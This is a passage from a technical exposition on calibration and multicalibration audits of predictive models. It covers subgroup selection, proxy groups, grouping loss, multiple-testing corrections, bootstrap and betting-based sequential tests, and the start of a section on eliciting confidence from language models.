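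The developer has to name the versions before anyone draws the sample. If every conceivable predictor were allowed, one of them would match the sample perfectly and could still be badly wrong on new cases. A large neural network that the developer may retrain freely comes close to this, because it can produce such a rich class of predictors that the bound requires an impractical number of labels. Drawing a fresh sample for each new version then takes fewer labels. With a thousand groups, each fresh sample requires another 2,600 labels in each cell.

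## 2023–2026: what a restricted list of subgroups leaves unchecked

Labels are expensive, so auditors usually check far fewer groups than the theory allows. Experiments with multicalibration often use a list of 10 to 20 groups, most of them based on attributes such as race, sex, age or income. An auditor may leave a group off the list because nobody named it, the data do not show who belongs to it, it is too small, or its definition combines too many attributes.

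### Four ways to shorten the list

An audit of legally protected groups may cover women and people over 60 but miss night-shift workers or patients scanned on one particular machine, even if the data identify them. Naming the groups that matter is also hard. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) reports that many engineers at Meta struggled to define such groups for their models and had no guidelines for doing so.

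Other groups are defined by attributes the auditor cannot observe. In American healthcare, privacy rules restrict access to sensitive data such as race, and some organizations never collected it. An audit without it covers racial groups only as far as the recorded attributes reveal race. For language models, the relevant attribute may be an unrecorded property of the question.

A minimum group size can exclude groups that together make up the whole population. Suppose a hospital network has 40 clinics, each with 2.5% of the patients, and the audit covers only groups of at least 5%. If predictions are 20 points too high in half the clinics and 20 points too low in the other half, the errors cancel in the network's average, and the auditor never checks any individual clinic. Software can also impose a minimum that users may not notice. MCGrad, Tax and colleagues' program, searches for miscalibrated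 groups automatically, but by default each group it forms needs at least 160 training cases, and the sum of p(1 − p) over those cases must be at least 20, where p is the predicted probability. For predictions near 50%, 160 cases are enough, but predictions near 1% require more than 2,000.

An audit that limits how many attributes it combines can also miss errors that appear only in larger combinations. Suppose the 4,000 questions also divide evenly into short and long ones, with u = +1 for short and −1 for long, and that the accuracy in each of the eight cells is 0.7 + 0.2·s·t·u. A constant 70% is then exactly right for every single attribute and every pair, but it is off by 20 points in all eight triples. With ten attributes, the same construction gives a model that passes on every combination of up to nine and is wrong by 20 points on every full profile. Such perfect cancellation is unlikely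 to arise by chance, but partial cancellation can also hide errors.

A program that chooses its own groups can have this gap too. MCGrad uses small decision trees, and standard tree-building software splits on one attribute at a time. In the original example of the 4,000 questions, neither language nor subject reduces the error by itself, so the software would have no basis for making the first split.

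### How far a guarantee reaches beyond the list

A guarantee on a checked group also says something about unchecked groups with nearly the same members. Let c be the checked group and S the unchecked one, and suppose they differ on a share δ of the population. Then

E( S(x) · (y − p(x)) ) = E( c(x) · (y − p(x)) ) + E( (S(x) − c(x)) · (y − p(x)) ).

The audit shows that the first term on the right, the checked group's average signed error weighted by its share of the population, is at most α in size. In the second term, S(x) − c(x) is zero except on a share δ of cases, and y − p(x) is never larger than 1 in size, so that term is at most δ. Dividing by the share of S gives

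| E( y − p(x) | S(x) = 1 ) | ≤ (α + δ) / Pr( S(x) = 1 ).

Suppose α is 0.005 and the two groups each make up 10% of the population and share nine tenths of their members. They then differ on 2% of the population, so δ is 0.02 and the bound is 0.025/0.10, or 25 points. Checking a near match can therefore certify almost nothing about a small group. With the same α and δ, the bound would be 5 points for a group that makes up half the population and 50 points for one that makes up 5%.

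A stricter tolerance would barely help, because 20 of the 25 points come from the mismatch. The full 25 points are possible only if the model is completely wrong about everyone who belongs to just one of the two groups. If the average error on those people is at most 30 points, the bound falls to 11 points. But the 30-point limit is an assumption about people the auditor has not checked, so it cannot be part of the certificate.

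Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues (2025), in *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups*, use a bound of this kind when the auditor lacks an attribute such as race. The auditor instead checks a proxy group, the people whom a second model assigns to the true group using other data. Someone with data that include the attribute measures the proxy's error rate, δ. The researchers prove the same bound for calibration at each predicted value. They also show that √(δ · MSE) can replace δ, where MSE is the model's mean squared error, but this helps only if the MSE is below δ.

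On 2018 survey data from about 200,000 Californians, with race removed, the method gave a certified upper bound of about 0.21 on an income model's worst size-weighted error. Correcting the model on the proxy groups lowered the bound to about 0.13. For a model that detects fluid around the lungs, tested on 127,118 chest X-rays with race and sex withheld, correction lowered the bound from 0.42 to 0.13.

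These guarantees are valid but weak. A size-weighted error of 0.13 allows an error of 65 points on a group that makes up a fifth of the population, and any error on a group that makes up less than 13%. In the income data, the proxy for white women was wrong for 12.2% of people. This probably accounts for most of the remaining 0.13, and correcting the income model does not improve the proxy. A proxy's low error rate can also be misleading, because if a group makes up 3% of the population, a proxy that puts nobody in it is wrong for only 3% of people. The proxy for Black women was wrong for 2.7%.

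### Fitting to a known list

A developer who knows the list can concentrate on getting those groups right. Suppose the list contains every combination of race, sex and age band, and within each combination half the loan applicants rent their homes and half own them. Renters repay 60% of the time and owners 80%. A lender that predicts a 70% chance of repayment for everyone passes the audit with no calibration error in any listed group, but its prediction is 10 percentage points too high for renters and 10 too low for owners.

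If the auditor also checks calibration at each predicted value, the developer can hide errors only by giving the same score to people with different risks, so that the errors cancel. A lender that gave renters a score of 80% and owners a score of 60% would fail the audit, because people with a score of 80% would repay only 60% of the time.

Errors can also remain in groups outside the list when nobody is trying to cheat. Tax and colleagues corrected logistic regression models on 11 public data sets with several methods. They measured the worst group's calibration error, divided by the error that chance would produce, on a short list of named groups and on a large set of automatically generated ones. Two methods received the named groups as inputs, while MCGrad received only the features that define them. Isotonic regression received neither. It replaces each score with an observed frequency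 while keeping the scores in order.

| Method | Average reduction on the named groups | Average reduction on the large set |
|---|---|---|
| Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' algorithm (given the groups) | 36% | 1.4% |
| A newer tree-based method (given the groups) | 51% | 11.9% |
| Isotonic regression | 16% | 9.6% |
| MCGrad | 54% | 56.1% |

The two methods that worked from the list did much better on the list than on the large set. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' algorithm increased the worst error on the large set for four of the 11 data sets. A drop from 36% to 1.4% is too large to dismiss, even though the researchers were comparing their own method with its rivals and the percentages in the two columns refer to different worst groups.

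### Publishing the list or keeping part of it back

Bank regulators face a similar choice when they test whether banks could survive a crisis. Leitner and Williams (2023), in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, analyse whether a regulator should reveal the models it uses in these tests. In their theory, revealing the models lets banks game the test, but keeping them secret can make banks avoid socially useful investments for fear of failing. Some disclosure may therefore be best, for example when banks have a strong appetite for risk. *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020), an earlier article with the same title, quotes the former Federal Reserve governor Daniel Tarullo, who warned that full disclosure would let banks "take risks in areas not well-captured by the stress test".

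Keeping the list secret could cause a similar problem in calibration audits. A developer who doesn't know which groups the auditor will check may decline to make predictions for communities with little data, in case one of them is on the list. The list also can't stay secret, because readers need it to interpret the certificate. Once the auditor has published the list, the next audit needs different groups.

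An auditor often doesn't need to keep secret which subgroups will be checked. If one labelled sample serves for every group, the auditor can announce and check a large class, such as all groups above a minimum size that are defined by up to three recorded attributes. With the same minimum size, checking thousands of groups takes only about 50% more labels than checking twenty. Announcing the class is not a problem, because a developer who fits a model to all of it has done what the auditor wanted.

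Withholding groups from the developer makes more sense when each group needs its own labels, for instance extra answers marked by experts. The auditor can then publish the class and the tolerance but draw the groups at random after the developer has frozen the model. If the model fails on 5% of the groups in the class, a random draw of 60 will include at least one failing group about 95% of the time. The draw would probably miss a single bad group among thousands, so the auditor should always check the groups that matter most, and can say so publicly. The auditor should also deposit the draw with a third party before seeing any outcomes, so the developer can verify that nobody picked the groups to make the model fail.

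### Same score, different risks

The lender who gives everyone 70% makes an error that statisticians call grouping loss. This is the variation in true probability among cases with the same score. Let q(x) be the true probability and m(x) the share of outcomes equal to 1 among cases with the same score as x. Then

E( (y − p(x))² ) = E( (p(x) − m(x))² ) + E( (m(x) − q(x))² ) + E( q(x)(1 − q(x)) ).

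The first term is the calibration error, the second is the grouping loss and the third is uncertainty that no model can remove. On the 4,000 questions, a constant prediction of 70% has a grouping loss of 0.04, if the accuracy in each cell is the true probability for its questions. As *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) explains, recalibration alone does not reduce grouping loss, because it replaces one score with another and cases that shared a score still share one afterwards.

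Nobody can observe q(x), so the grouping loss is hard to measure. In *Beyond calibration*, Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) estimate a lower limit. They take cases with similar scores, use half of them to fit a decision tree that splits them into regions, and compare the model's accuracy across regions on the other half. After they subtract the effects of sampling noise and binning, any remaining differences are grouping loss. The true loss may be higher, because probabilities can also vary within a region.

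They applied this method to 15 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Most of the classifiers had substantial grouping loss, even after recalibration, on a collection of paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of the same kinds of objects. The classifiers had little or none on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Similarly, a text classifier trained on five topics from Yahoo Answers showed no sign of grouping loss on those topics but did on five new ones. A certificate based on familiar data may therefore be weak evidence of how the model treats groups in unfamiliar data.

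In 2025, follow-up work addressed what grouping loss costs the people who act on a score. Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, consider cases with a calibrated score m and grouping loss G, and a user who acts when the probability is above a threshold t. If m is at least t, the extra cost per case is between

K · max( 0, G − (1 − m)(m − t) ) and (K/2) · ( √(G + (m − t)²) − (m − t) ),

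where K is the cost of acting wrongly plus the cost of wrongly failing to act. In the earlier example of checking answers, a needless check costs $4, and failing to check a wrong answer costs $6 more than checking it, so K is $10. With m = 0.7, t = 0.6 and G = 0.04, the grouping loss costs between $0.10 and $0.62 per question, or between $400 and about $2,500 in total. The predictor that gave each cell its own accuracy did in fact save $2,000. If checking cost $6 instead, the threshold would be 40%. Every cell is above that, so the grouping loss would cost nothing.

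Perez-Lebel and Varoquaux's team then tried nine ways of improving six language classifiers on 14 hate speech datasets. Newer recalibration methods did no better than isotonic regression. Retraining the last layer of the network, or fitting a tree-based model on top of it, helped more, but one of the tree-based models took about ten million times as much computing as isotonic regression. The team's estimate of how much calibration error and grouping loss together worsened decisions explained 83% of the variation in how much retraining helped. Ordinary measures of calibration error explained at most 20%, so an auditor who reports only those tells users little about how much their decisions could improve.

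### Whether ordinary training is enough

Long lists would matter less if ordinary training produced models that are calibrated on most groups. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) explores a theoretical reason to expect this. If a model is allowed to become more complex, correcting its predictions on a miscalibrated group lowers its squared error. A training method that found every such improvement would therefore leave no group miscalibrated.

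This argument is weak for small groups. Correcting an error of g on a share μ of the population lowers the average squared error by μg². If no remaining correction could lower it by more than 0.0001, a group with 10% of the population can be off by at most about 3 percentage points, but a group with 1% can be off by as much as 10.

Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, tested the idea on five data sets of ordinary tables, two of images and two of text. They trained more than 1,000 models on the tables alone and ran two families of multicalibration algorithms over 45,000 times in all. For each data set they defined 10 to 20 groups and measured the calibration error of the worst one, using a smoothed version of the ECE that needs no bins. These are some of their results, with the better of the two algorithms in the third column:

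| Task and model | Ordinary training | Multicalibration | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical visits, neural network | 0.086 | 0.076 | 0.089 |
| Medical visits, naive Bayes | 0.287 | 0.104 | 0.122 |
| Toxic comments, DistilBERT | 0.060 | 0.043 | 0.032 |
| Product reviews, ResNet-56 | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.078 |

On most of the tabular datasets, multicalibration hardly improved neural networks, random forests or logistic regression. The exception was a set of mortgage applications, where multicalibration lowered the worst group's error by 0.03 to 0.07. Model types that tend to be badly calibrated, such as naive Bayes, almost always improved by 0.05 or more, but isotonic regression often helped nearly as much. On images and text, the better multicalibration algorithm improved the worst group in five of six experiments, and isotonic regression did so in four.

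These results support the claim that well-trained models are nearly multicalibrated, but only for short lists of named groups. A second set of groups led to much the same conclusions. Even on a short list, the neural network for medical visits had a worst-group error more than three times its overall error of 0.024. Part of that difference may be noise, since the data set covers only about 11,000 people.

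Tax and colleagues reached a different conclusion a year later. With the large set of groups, isotonic regression removed less than a tenth of the worst error on average, while MCGrad removed more than half. Differences in method help explain the disagreement. Tax and colleagues used more groups and much larger data sets, with up to 3.2 million cases. Their measure also divides each error by its expected noise, so even a small error gets a high score in a very large sample. *MCGrad* therefore provides strong evidence that errors remain outside short lists of groups, but weaker evidence that those errors are large. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) still cites Hansen and colleagues' finding, but limits it to some benchmark tasks and some families of groups.

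Meta has used MCGrad on hundreds of models, which together make more than a million predictions a second. In live trials, it significantly outperformed the existing recalibration method on 24 of 27 models. On a second platform, it lowered the overall ECE of 86% of 120 models, with a median reduction of 54%. But in the worst-affected tenth of those models, ECE rose by at least 7.6%, which Tax and colleagues attribute mostly to engineers' mistakes in specifying the data. All these figures measure performance on the whole population. They show that correcting many groups at once need not harm a commercial model, but not how well any particular group fared.

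### What a longer list costs

Correcting a model for more groups can affect its accuracy, but checking more groups does not, because an audit leaves the model unchanged. In one of Hansen and colleagues' experiments on the mortgage data, reducing the worst group's error lowered accuracy by about 2%. Such losses were clearest when they held back 40% to 80% of the training data for the corrections. MCGrad stops when another round would increase the error on held-out data, and it never made the models less accurate on the public data sets.

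Correcting a model for a long list of subgroups can also slow it down. In Tax and colleagues' tests with a thousand groups, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' algorithm took about 5 milliseconds per prediction, while MCGrad took about 0.02 milliseconds. The slower method may not be practical for a website that has to respond immediately.

Having too few labels remains the main obstacle to auditing small groups. In a blog post, the computer scientist Jessica Hullman describes medical researchers who consider calibration for every combination of patient characteristics utopian and ordinary calibration sufficient. Others agree that the data requirements are extreme but still see value in testing particular groups for poor calibration. The second position fits the evidence better, because a search that cannot certify every group may still find one whose predictions need correcting.

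*Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (Futami and Ishida, 2026) shows how to audit a group without a full set of labels. If the overall rate of positive cases is known, an auditor can estimate the group's error from a sample of confirmed positive cases and a sample of unlabelled ones. Suppose 10% of all patients have a disease, and 30% of the confirmed patients belong to a certain group. Group members with the disease then make up 3% of all patients. If the group contains 20% of all patients, its true rate is 15%, so a model that predicts 10% on average for the group is 5 points too low. The method assumes that the confirmed patients are a random sample of everyone with the disease. If doctors miss the disease more often in this group, the estimated rate will be too low, and a model that underestimates the group's risk may look well calibrated.

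## 2023–2026: subgroups chosen after the outcomes are known

A search for badly calibrated groups can also find groups whose predictions don't need correcting. Kearns and colleagues point out the extreme case, which is the group of people a classifier got wrong. Every imperfect model has such a group, so finding it is not evidence against the model.

This is a post hoc subgroup, meaning that somebody chose it after looking at the outcomes used to judge it. Milder cases are harder to dismiss. In an example from Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, a group of people did better than predicted, either because the model underestimated their chances or because they were lucky. The auditor cannot tell which from the outcomes that led them to the group, but can check new members, who should also do better than predicted if the model was at fault. That check requires a rule for recognising new members,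 and nobody has one for the people a model is going to misclassify.

If people choose groups after the outcomes are known, an auditor who searches long enough will find spurious failures, and a developer who picks the groups can hide real ones. Fixing the rules beforehand, as von Mises demanded, would prevent both, but it would also stop auditors from using the outcomes to learn which groups to check.

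### False alarms among 200 groups

Suppose a model answers 100 questions on each of 200 topics, always states 70% confidence, and has a 70% chance of being right on every question. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its share of right answers in each topic still varies by chance, with a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 4.6 points.

An auditor who tests each topic separately at the 5% level will flag any gap above 9 points, and about ten of the 200 topics will exceed that by chance. The largest gap is typically about 2.9 standard errors, or 13 points, so an audit of this perfectly calibrated model will typically find a topic with an accuracy of about 57% or 83%. Someone who heard only about that topic would estimate the chance of a gap that large at less than one in 200.

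Merging groups makes a false gap look more significant. If the auditor combines the 20 topics with the lowest scores and calls them "specialist subjects", the model will be right on about 62% of these 2,000 questions. The standard error for a group of that size is 1 point, so the gap from 70% looks like eight standard errors. On fresh questions from the same 20 topics, accuracy would return to about 70%.

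The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% risk equally among the 200 topics. Each topic gets 0.025%, which raises the threshold to 3.66 standard errors, or about 17 points. This reduces the audit's power, the chance of detecting a real error. Suppose the model's true accuracy on one topic is 55%. An auditor who tested only that topic would detect the error about 89% of the time, but one who tests all 200 will detect it only a little over a third of the time. When the second auditor detects the error, the observed gap will average about 20 points, although the true gap is 15, because only samples that overstate the gap pass the threshold.

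### Clean reports from bad models

Suppose the model is right only half the time on 20 of the 200 topics, and 70% of the time on the rest. With the 17-point threshold, the auditor will catch about 15 of the 20 bad topics. But the developer sees the results first and may leave some topics out, perhaps saying that the labels were poor or the topics were out of scope. The report is clean if no remaining topic exceeds the threshold.

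| Topics the developer may drop | Chance of a clean report |
|---|---|
| None | less than one in a billion |
| 10 | 1% |
| 15 | 54% |
| 20 | more than 99% |

An audit that was certain to fail becomes almost certain to pass when the developer leaves out a tenth of the topics. The report could truthfully state that the auditor found no errors in any of the 180 topics listed.

A developer who can freely choose a short list of topics can hide an error that affects every topic. Suppose its model states 70% confidence but is right only 60% of the time on each of 200 topics. By chance, the model's measured accuracy will fall within 3 points of 70% on about 18 topics. The developer can nearly always find at least ten such topics and publish only those.

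*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes the same problem in machine learning, where people test many models on one data set and report the best. The paper notes that correcting for this is easy if the full list of tests is known and does not depend on the data. Readers of a certificate therefore need to know every group the auditor examined, including those missing from the report. The auditor should keep that list, since the developer has a reason to shorten it.

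### Choosing freely within a declared class

If the auditor declares a class of groups beforehand and uses a margin that holds for all of them at once, anyone may pick groups from that class after seeing the results. Dwork and colleagues point out that once a sample is large enough for a whole class of limited complexity, how the analyst chooses within the class no longer matters.

A joint margin also makes selective reporting much less misleading. If the overconfident model scores 68% on one of the flattering topics, the interval for that topic runs from about 51% to 85%, which includes the true 60%. The developer can still withhold the other topics, but the published intervals will be too wide to make a strong case for the model, and there is at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true values.

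This protection assumes that the cases are independent and come from one population, and that the class of subgroups is small or simple enough. Kearns and colleagues criticise Zhang and Neill's (2016) method for trying to audit all possible subgroups, which risks overfitting. An unlimited class includes the group of misclassified people, and any margin wide enough to cover that group would be too wide to be useful.

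Bonferroni's correction also wastes power when groups overlap. "Women over 60" and "women over 61" have almost the same members, but the correction counts them as two separate tests.

### Bootstrap bounds for every group at once

Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, avoid this waste by measuring how the groups' errors vary together. Their method needs only the model's predictions and the outcomes on cases it was not trained on. For a calibration audit, a group consists of the members of one subgroup who receive one predicted value, and its gap is the average of y − p(x). The auditor then proceeds as follows:

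1. Calculate the gap for every group.
2. Draw a new sample of the same size from the audit data, with replacement, and calculate all the gaps again. Statisticians call this a bootstrap sample.
3. Note how far each gap has moved, scale the movement for the group's size, and keep only the largest.
4. Repeat this several hundred times, and set the margin so that 95% of these largest movements fall within it.

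Estimates for two groups with nearly the same members move together, so including both hardly changes the largest movement. For groups above a minimum share of the population, the margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the group's size, as it would be for a single group. Below that minimum, the margin widens faster as groups get smaller. With a minimum of 1%, a group with 0.5% of the population gets a margin 2.8 times as wide as its size alone would require.

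The theorem assumes a bounded error measure and a class of finite VC dimension, and it promises the stated confidence only as the sample grows. Cherian and Candès checked smaller samples by simulation. They fitted a straight line to data whose scatter increased from left to right, then looked for stretches of the line where the mean squared error was below 0.5. These are the results for 90% confidence bounds, over 200 trials:

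| Audit cases | All bounds correct | Good stretches certified |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 84% | 15% |
| 200 | 81% | 27% |
| 400 | 84.5% | 43% |
| 800 | 88.5% | 61% |
| 1,600 | 88% | 74% |

In trials with 200 cases, at least one bound was wrong 19% of the time instead of the promised 10%. Cherian and Candès call the gap between promised and actual confidence minimal, which is fair for the larger samples but not for this one. An auditor with a few hundred cases should not take the stated confidence level literally.

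Certification is much harder when a model only just meets the standard. In another simulation, a model's ranges were meant to contain the outcome 90% of the time. With 1,600 cases, the method certified only 5.5% of the stretches where the ranges met that target. With 4,000 cases, the method could guarantee that the ranges contained the outcome at least 80.2% of the time on every stretch covering a fifth of the scale. That guarantee covered 1,275 overlapping stretches of various lengths.

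### Flagging bad groups

Wrongly flagging a group usually does less harm than wrongly certifying one, because someone can check the flag. Cherian and Candès therefore use a weaker guarantee for flagging, which limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are false. The auditor ranks the groups from strongest to weakest evidence, and the threshold becomes less strict as more groups pass it. In the example with 20 bad topics, allowing a 5% false discovery rate lowers the threshold from 17 points to about 13. The auditor then finds 18 or 19 of the bad topics instead of 15, with about one false alarm.

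The paper's proof covers groups that do not overlap, and overlapping groups if the error measure takes only the values 0 and 1. The paper also tests the method on Californian income data, including in settings the proof does not cover. In these tests, the permitted share of false flags was 10%, and the actual share averaged at most 4.5% at every sample size.

They then applied both methods to COMPAS, a program that American courts use to score defendants' risk of reoffending. The data covered 6,781 people, and the groups were combinations of race, sex and age. Nearly every group under 25 had a false positive rate at least 5 points above average, meaning that people in these groups who did not reoffend were more likely than average to have been labeled high-risk. Earlier work had found a high false positive rate for African-American defendants, which they traced mainly to the younger defendants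 in that group.

The results are different for a calibration audit, which measures how often people with a high-risk label reoffended. With 90% confidence, that rate was at least 1.87 points higher for African-American defendants than for white defendants, so the label did not overstate African-American defendants' risk relative to that of white defendants. But the search flagged women, women under 25 and white women under 25 for rates at least 5 points below average, which an audit limited to race would have missed.

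### Searching one half and testing the other

When a class is too large for a joint margin, or when nobody can say in advance what to look for, Cherian and Candès suggest splitting the data. The auditor searches one half for groups, for example by fitting a decision tree, and tests only those groups on the other half. Modenesi and colleagues keep each unit, such as a hospital, entirely in one half. Otherwise a quirk of one hospital's records could appear in both halves and look like confirmation.

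When the list of groups is short, splitting the data makes miscalibration harder to detect than testing every group on the full data. With 200 topics of 100 questions, each half has 50 questions per topic, and the standard error rises from 4.6 to 6.5 points. Suppose the auditor picks the five worst topics from the first half and tests each at the 1% level on the second. The threshold is still about 17 points, as it is when testing all 200 topics on the full data. A topic with a true accuracy of 55% must also make the shortlist, and overall the auditor detects it only about a fifth of the time.

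The threshold on the second half would be the same even if the auditor had searched a billion groups in the first half. They could search with any software, or read through the wrong answers and guess at a pattern. Only the few groups they finally choose need a rule that can be applied to new cases.

### Using the second half more than once

After a failed test, an auditor will be tempted to revise the group and test it again on the same held-back half. Dwork and colleagues showed the danger using data with no pattern. They generated 20,000 records, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label decided by a coin toss, and held back half of the records. They kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both halves and built a classifier from the 500 strongest. It was right on 63% of the held-back records, although no classifier can beat 50% on new ones. An auditor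 who keeps confirming groups on one held-back set and then merges them makes the same mistake.

Their remedy, Thresholdout, lets the analyst use the held-back data only through the kind of check that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues use in training. The check either confirms an average or returns a slightly noisy correction. Each correction uses up one unit of a fixed budget, and the algorithm stops when the budget runs out. In the experiment, Thresholdout prevented the false 63% result.

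The number of cases needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions, and at most in proportion to the budget. But the constants are so large that, for 1,000 questions, a budget of ten and a tolerance of 5 points, the formula in the proof requires about 70 million held-back cases. Dwork and colleagues do not intend these constants for direct use. Their experiment used much looser settings, which the theorem does not cover.

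They also describe a simpler scheme that answers only "confirmed" or "not confirmed". If it stops after ten "not confirmed" answers, 1,000 questions can produce at most about 3 × 10²³ different sequences of answers. The number of cases needed depends on the logarithm of that figure, so a union bound over all the sequences requires about 13,000 cases, which is feasible for an auditor. Checking 1,000 quantities declared in advance requires about 2,100.

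*The Generic Holdout* (2018) points out that a reusable holdout with n cases can handle only about n² bad hypotheses. It recommends exploring one set with any method and confirming the findings on the other before publication.

### Betting against a model in use

A deployed model keeps producing new outcomes, and its auditor will want to check them more than once. Testing at the 5% level after each of ten equal batches gives a false alarm about 19% of the time. In *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (2023), Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues tried repeated testing on credit, census and insurance data, and the false alarm rate exceeded 50% in some settings. They propose that the auditor instead bet against the model, as Ville's gambler bet against a sequence.

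Suppose the model states 70% on a topic, and the auditor suspects that its true accuracy is 50%. The auditor starts with an imaginary dollar, multiplies it by 5/7 after each right answer and by 5/3 after each wrong one. If the stated 70% is correct, the expected factor is

0.7 × 5/7 + 0.3 × 5/3 = 1,

so the bet is fair. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the money ever reaches $20 is then at most 5%, however often the auditor looks and whenever they stop. If the true accuracy is 50%, the money grows by about 9% per question and reaches $20 after about 34 questions.

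With 200 topics, the auditor bets separately on each and waits for one bet to reach 200 × $20 = $4,000. Chugg and colleagues adjust for several groups in the same way. The bet on a topic with 50% accuracy takes about 95 questions to get there. After 100 questions, the money has reached $4,000 only if at most 50 answers were right, a gap of 20 points. The Bonferroni threshold for a single look was 17 points, so being free to look at any time raises the required gap by 3 points here.

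The auditor in this example happened to guess the size of the error. Chugg and colleagues instead use an algorithm that adjusts the stakes according to earlier results. The expected number of cases needed to detect a true gap of Δ grows roughly as 1/Δ², as it would for any good test. Their test compares a model's average predictions between groups, so it tests fairness rather than calibration. Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, developed bets against calibration. In simulations, the power of these bets was competitive with that of existing tests, which require a fixed evaluation period.

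*Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) notes that multiplying the winnings from bets together no longer gives a valid test when forecasts are made more than one period ahead, because the outcomes arrive late. The auditor must then either change the stopping rule or apply a correction factor to each bet.

Betting also lets an auditor use post hoc subgroups without invalidating the test. Ville's inequality holds as long as the auditor places each bet before seeing its outcome. An auditor can study the first 5,000 answers, notice that the model does badly on contract law, and bet against it on the next contract questions. Although the old answers suggested the group, the auditor chose it before seeing the new outcomes. The auditor can change groups as often as they like, which is like making a new data split before every case.

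*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* develops an adaptive test of this kind that doesn't require the auditor to identify the worst subgroup or estimate its accuracy. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) also tests one case at a time, to decide with as few queries as possible whether a classifier's disparity is within a regulator's tolerance.

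An auditor who has won nothing may have bet on the wrong groups, so the result does not show that the model is calibrated. Chugg and colleagues also give no guarantee of catching a temporary error.

### Checking every subgroup in the sample

Some methods are meant to work without a declared list of subgroups. *On the Role of Calibration in Benchmarking Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) describes a test by Feng and colleagues that checks all the subgroups in the audit data for miscalibration in a single pass. The test cannot count misclassified people as a subgroup, because every imperfect model would then fail.

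In *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning*, O'Neill and Costello (2026) define "every subgroup" as every combination of recorded attributes, whether it specifies all of them or only some. In Adult, a census data set for predicting income, 45,222 people have 1,376 different full profiles, and another 81,380 combinations specify only some attributes. For each combination, O'Neill and Costello start from a uniform prior, which treats all possible rates as equally likely, and update it with the group's outcomes. They then calculate a range for the number of positive outcomes in a new sample of the same size. A model's yes-or-no predictions for the group are consistent with the data if the number of yeses lies within that range.

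They also built a classifier that satisfies this condition for every combination at once. It must give the same answer to everyone with the same full profile, and it abstains if the data rule out both answers. For example, if 50 of 100 people with the same profile have the outcome, neither "all yes" nor "all no" is plausible. On Adult, it abstains for 50.4% of people.

This tests decisions, and its results don't apply to stated probabilities. A predictor that gave each of those 100 people a 50% chance would be perfectly calibrated. In one of the paper's examples, a model corrected for multicalibration predicts "yes" for all 737 members of a group of bank customers, only five of whom accepted the bank's offer. But O'Neill and Costello counted any probability above the overall acceptance rate as a yes, so the model's probabilities may have been much less wrong than those predictions suggest.

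The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds. O'Neill and Costello set the significance level as high as they could while still finding predictions that satisfied every group, which on Adult meant one in ten million. This makes the accepted ranges very wide. In one group of 103 women, 34 had high incomes, and any number of yeses from 2 to 67 would have passed. Because the data determine the level, it is not an error rate for the audit. If it were, the chance of at least one false alarm could reach 0.8% on Adult and 29% on the bank data, because the procedure does not adjust the level for the number of groups.

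Searching is still a problem with the Bayesian calculation. In the example of 200 topics, the topic with 57 right answers out of 100 has a 95% interval for its accuracy of about 47% to 66% under a uniform prior, which wrongly excludes 70%. A prior fitted to all 200 topics would pull the estimate back to nearly 70%, because the topics differ no more than chance allows. O'Neill and Costello mention earlier work that uses data from related groups to estimate small ones in this way, but they use the uniform prior throughout.

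O'Neill and Costello's strongest result is on COMPAS, where their classifier was right 77.6% of the time, against 67% to 69% for its rivals, not counting the people for whom it abstained. They measured this on the same 5,388 defendants whose outcomes the classifier had used. These defendants have 1,485 different profiles, so many profiles have only a few members. In small groups both answers usually pass, and the program then chooses the one that most members had, unless larger groups prevent it. Even if coin tosses had decided the outcomes, that choice would be right for 75% of people in groups of three. O'Neill and Costello argue that their method cannot overfit, because small groups get wide ranges. But those wide ranges allow the program to copy the sample, and they have not yet tested the method on held-back data. For now, the method can establish that a set of decisions does not grossly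 contradict the recorded outcomes in any combination of attributes, but it cannot certify how a model will do on new people.

### What an exploratory finding is good for

An auditor can use a search for subgroups to decide where to collect more labels. Suppose a search of 200 topics finds one with 57% accuracy. The auditor can collect 200 new questions on that topic, and because only one group is now being tested, the threshold is about 6 points. The new result will fall within the threshold about 95% of the time if the 57% was due to chance, and the auditor will confirm the error about 97% of the time if it was real. The follow-up adds 1% to the 20,000 labels used in the original audit. It also gives an unbiased estimate of the size of the error, which the original search tends to exaggerate.

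Users and auditors can take some precautions before confirmation. If answers are easy to check by hand and mistakes would be serious, a user can have people check the model's answers on that topic while the new labels come in. The auditor can also read the wrong answers. If most of them cite a law that has since changed, the model will probably make the same mistake in other topics that depend on that law, and the auditor can name those topics before looking at their results.

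## 2024–2026: calibration audits of language models

In the example of the 4,000 questions, the model stated a probability for every answer, and every question was labeled with its language and subject. Real language models rarely give a probability unless asked, and users' questions come without labels. So an auditor has to decide how to obtain the model's confidence and which subgroups to form, and either decision can change the result.

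### Obtaining a confidence

Researchers usually obtain p(x), the model's confidence in its answer, in one of three ways.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and computes a probability for each possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, an auditor can read off the probabilities of the letters A to D. For a free answer, the auditor can show the model its own answer, ask whether it is correct, and calculate

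p(x) = Pr( "True" ) / ( Pr( "True" ) + Pr( "False" ) ).

Many companies don't give outsiders these token probabilities. The auditor can instead ask the model to state the probability that its answer is correct, or ask the same question 20 times with some randomness and count how often the same answer comes back.

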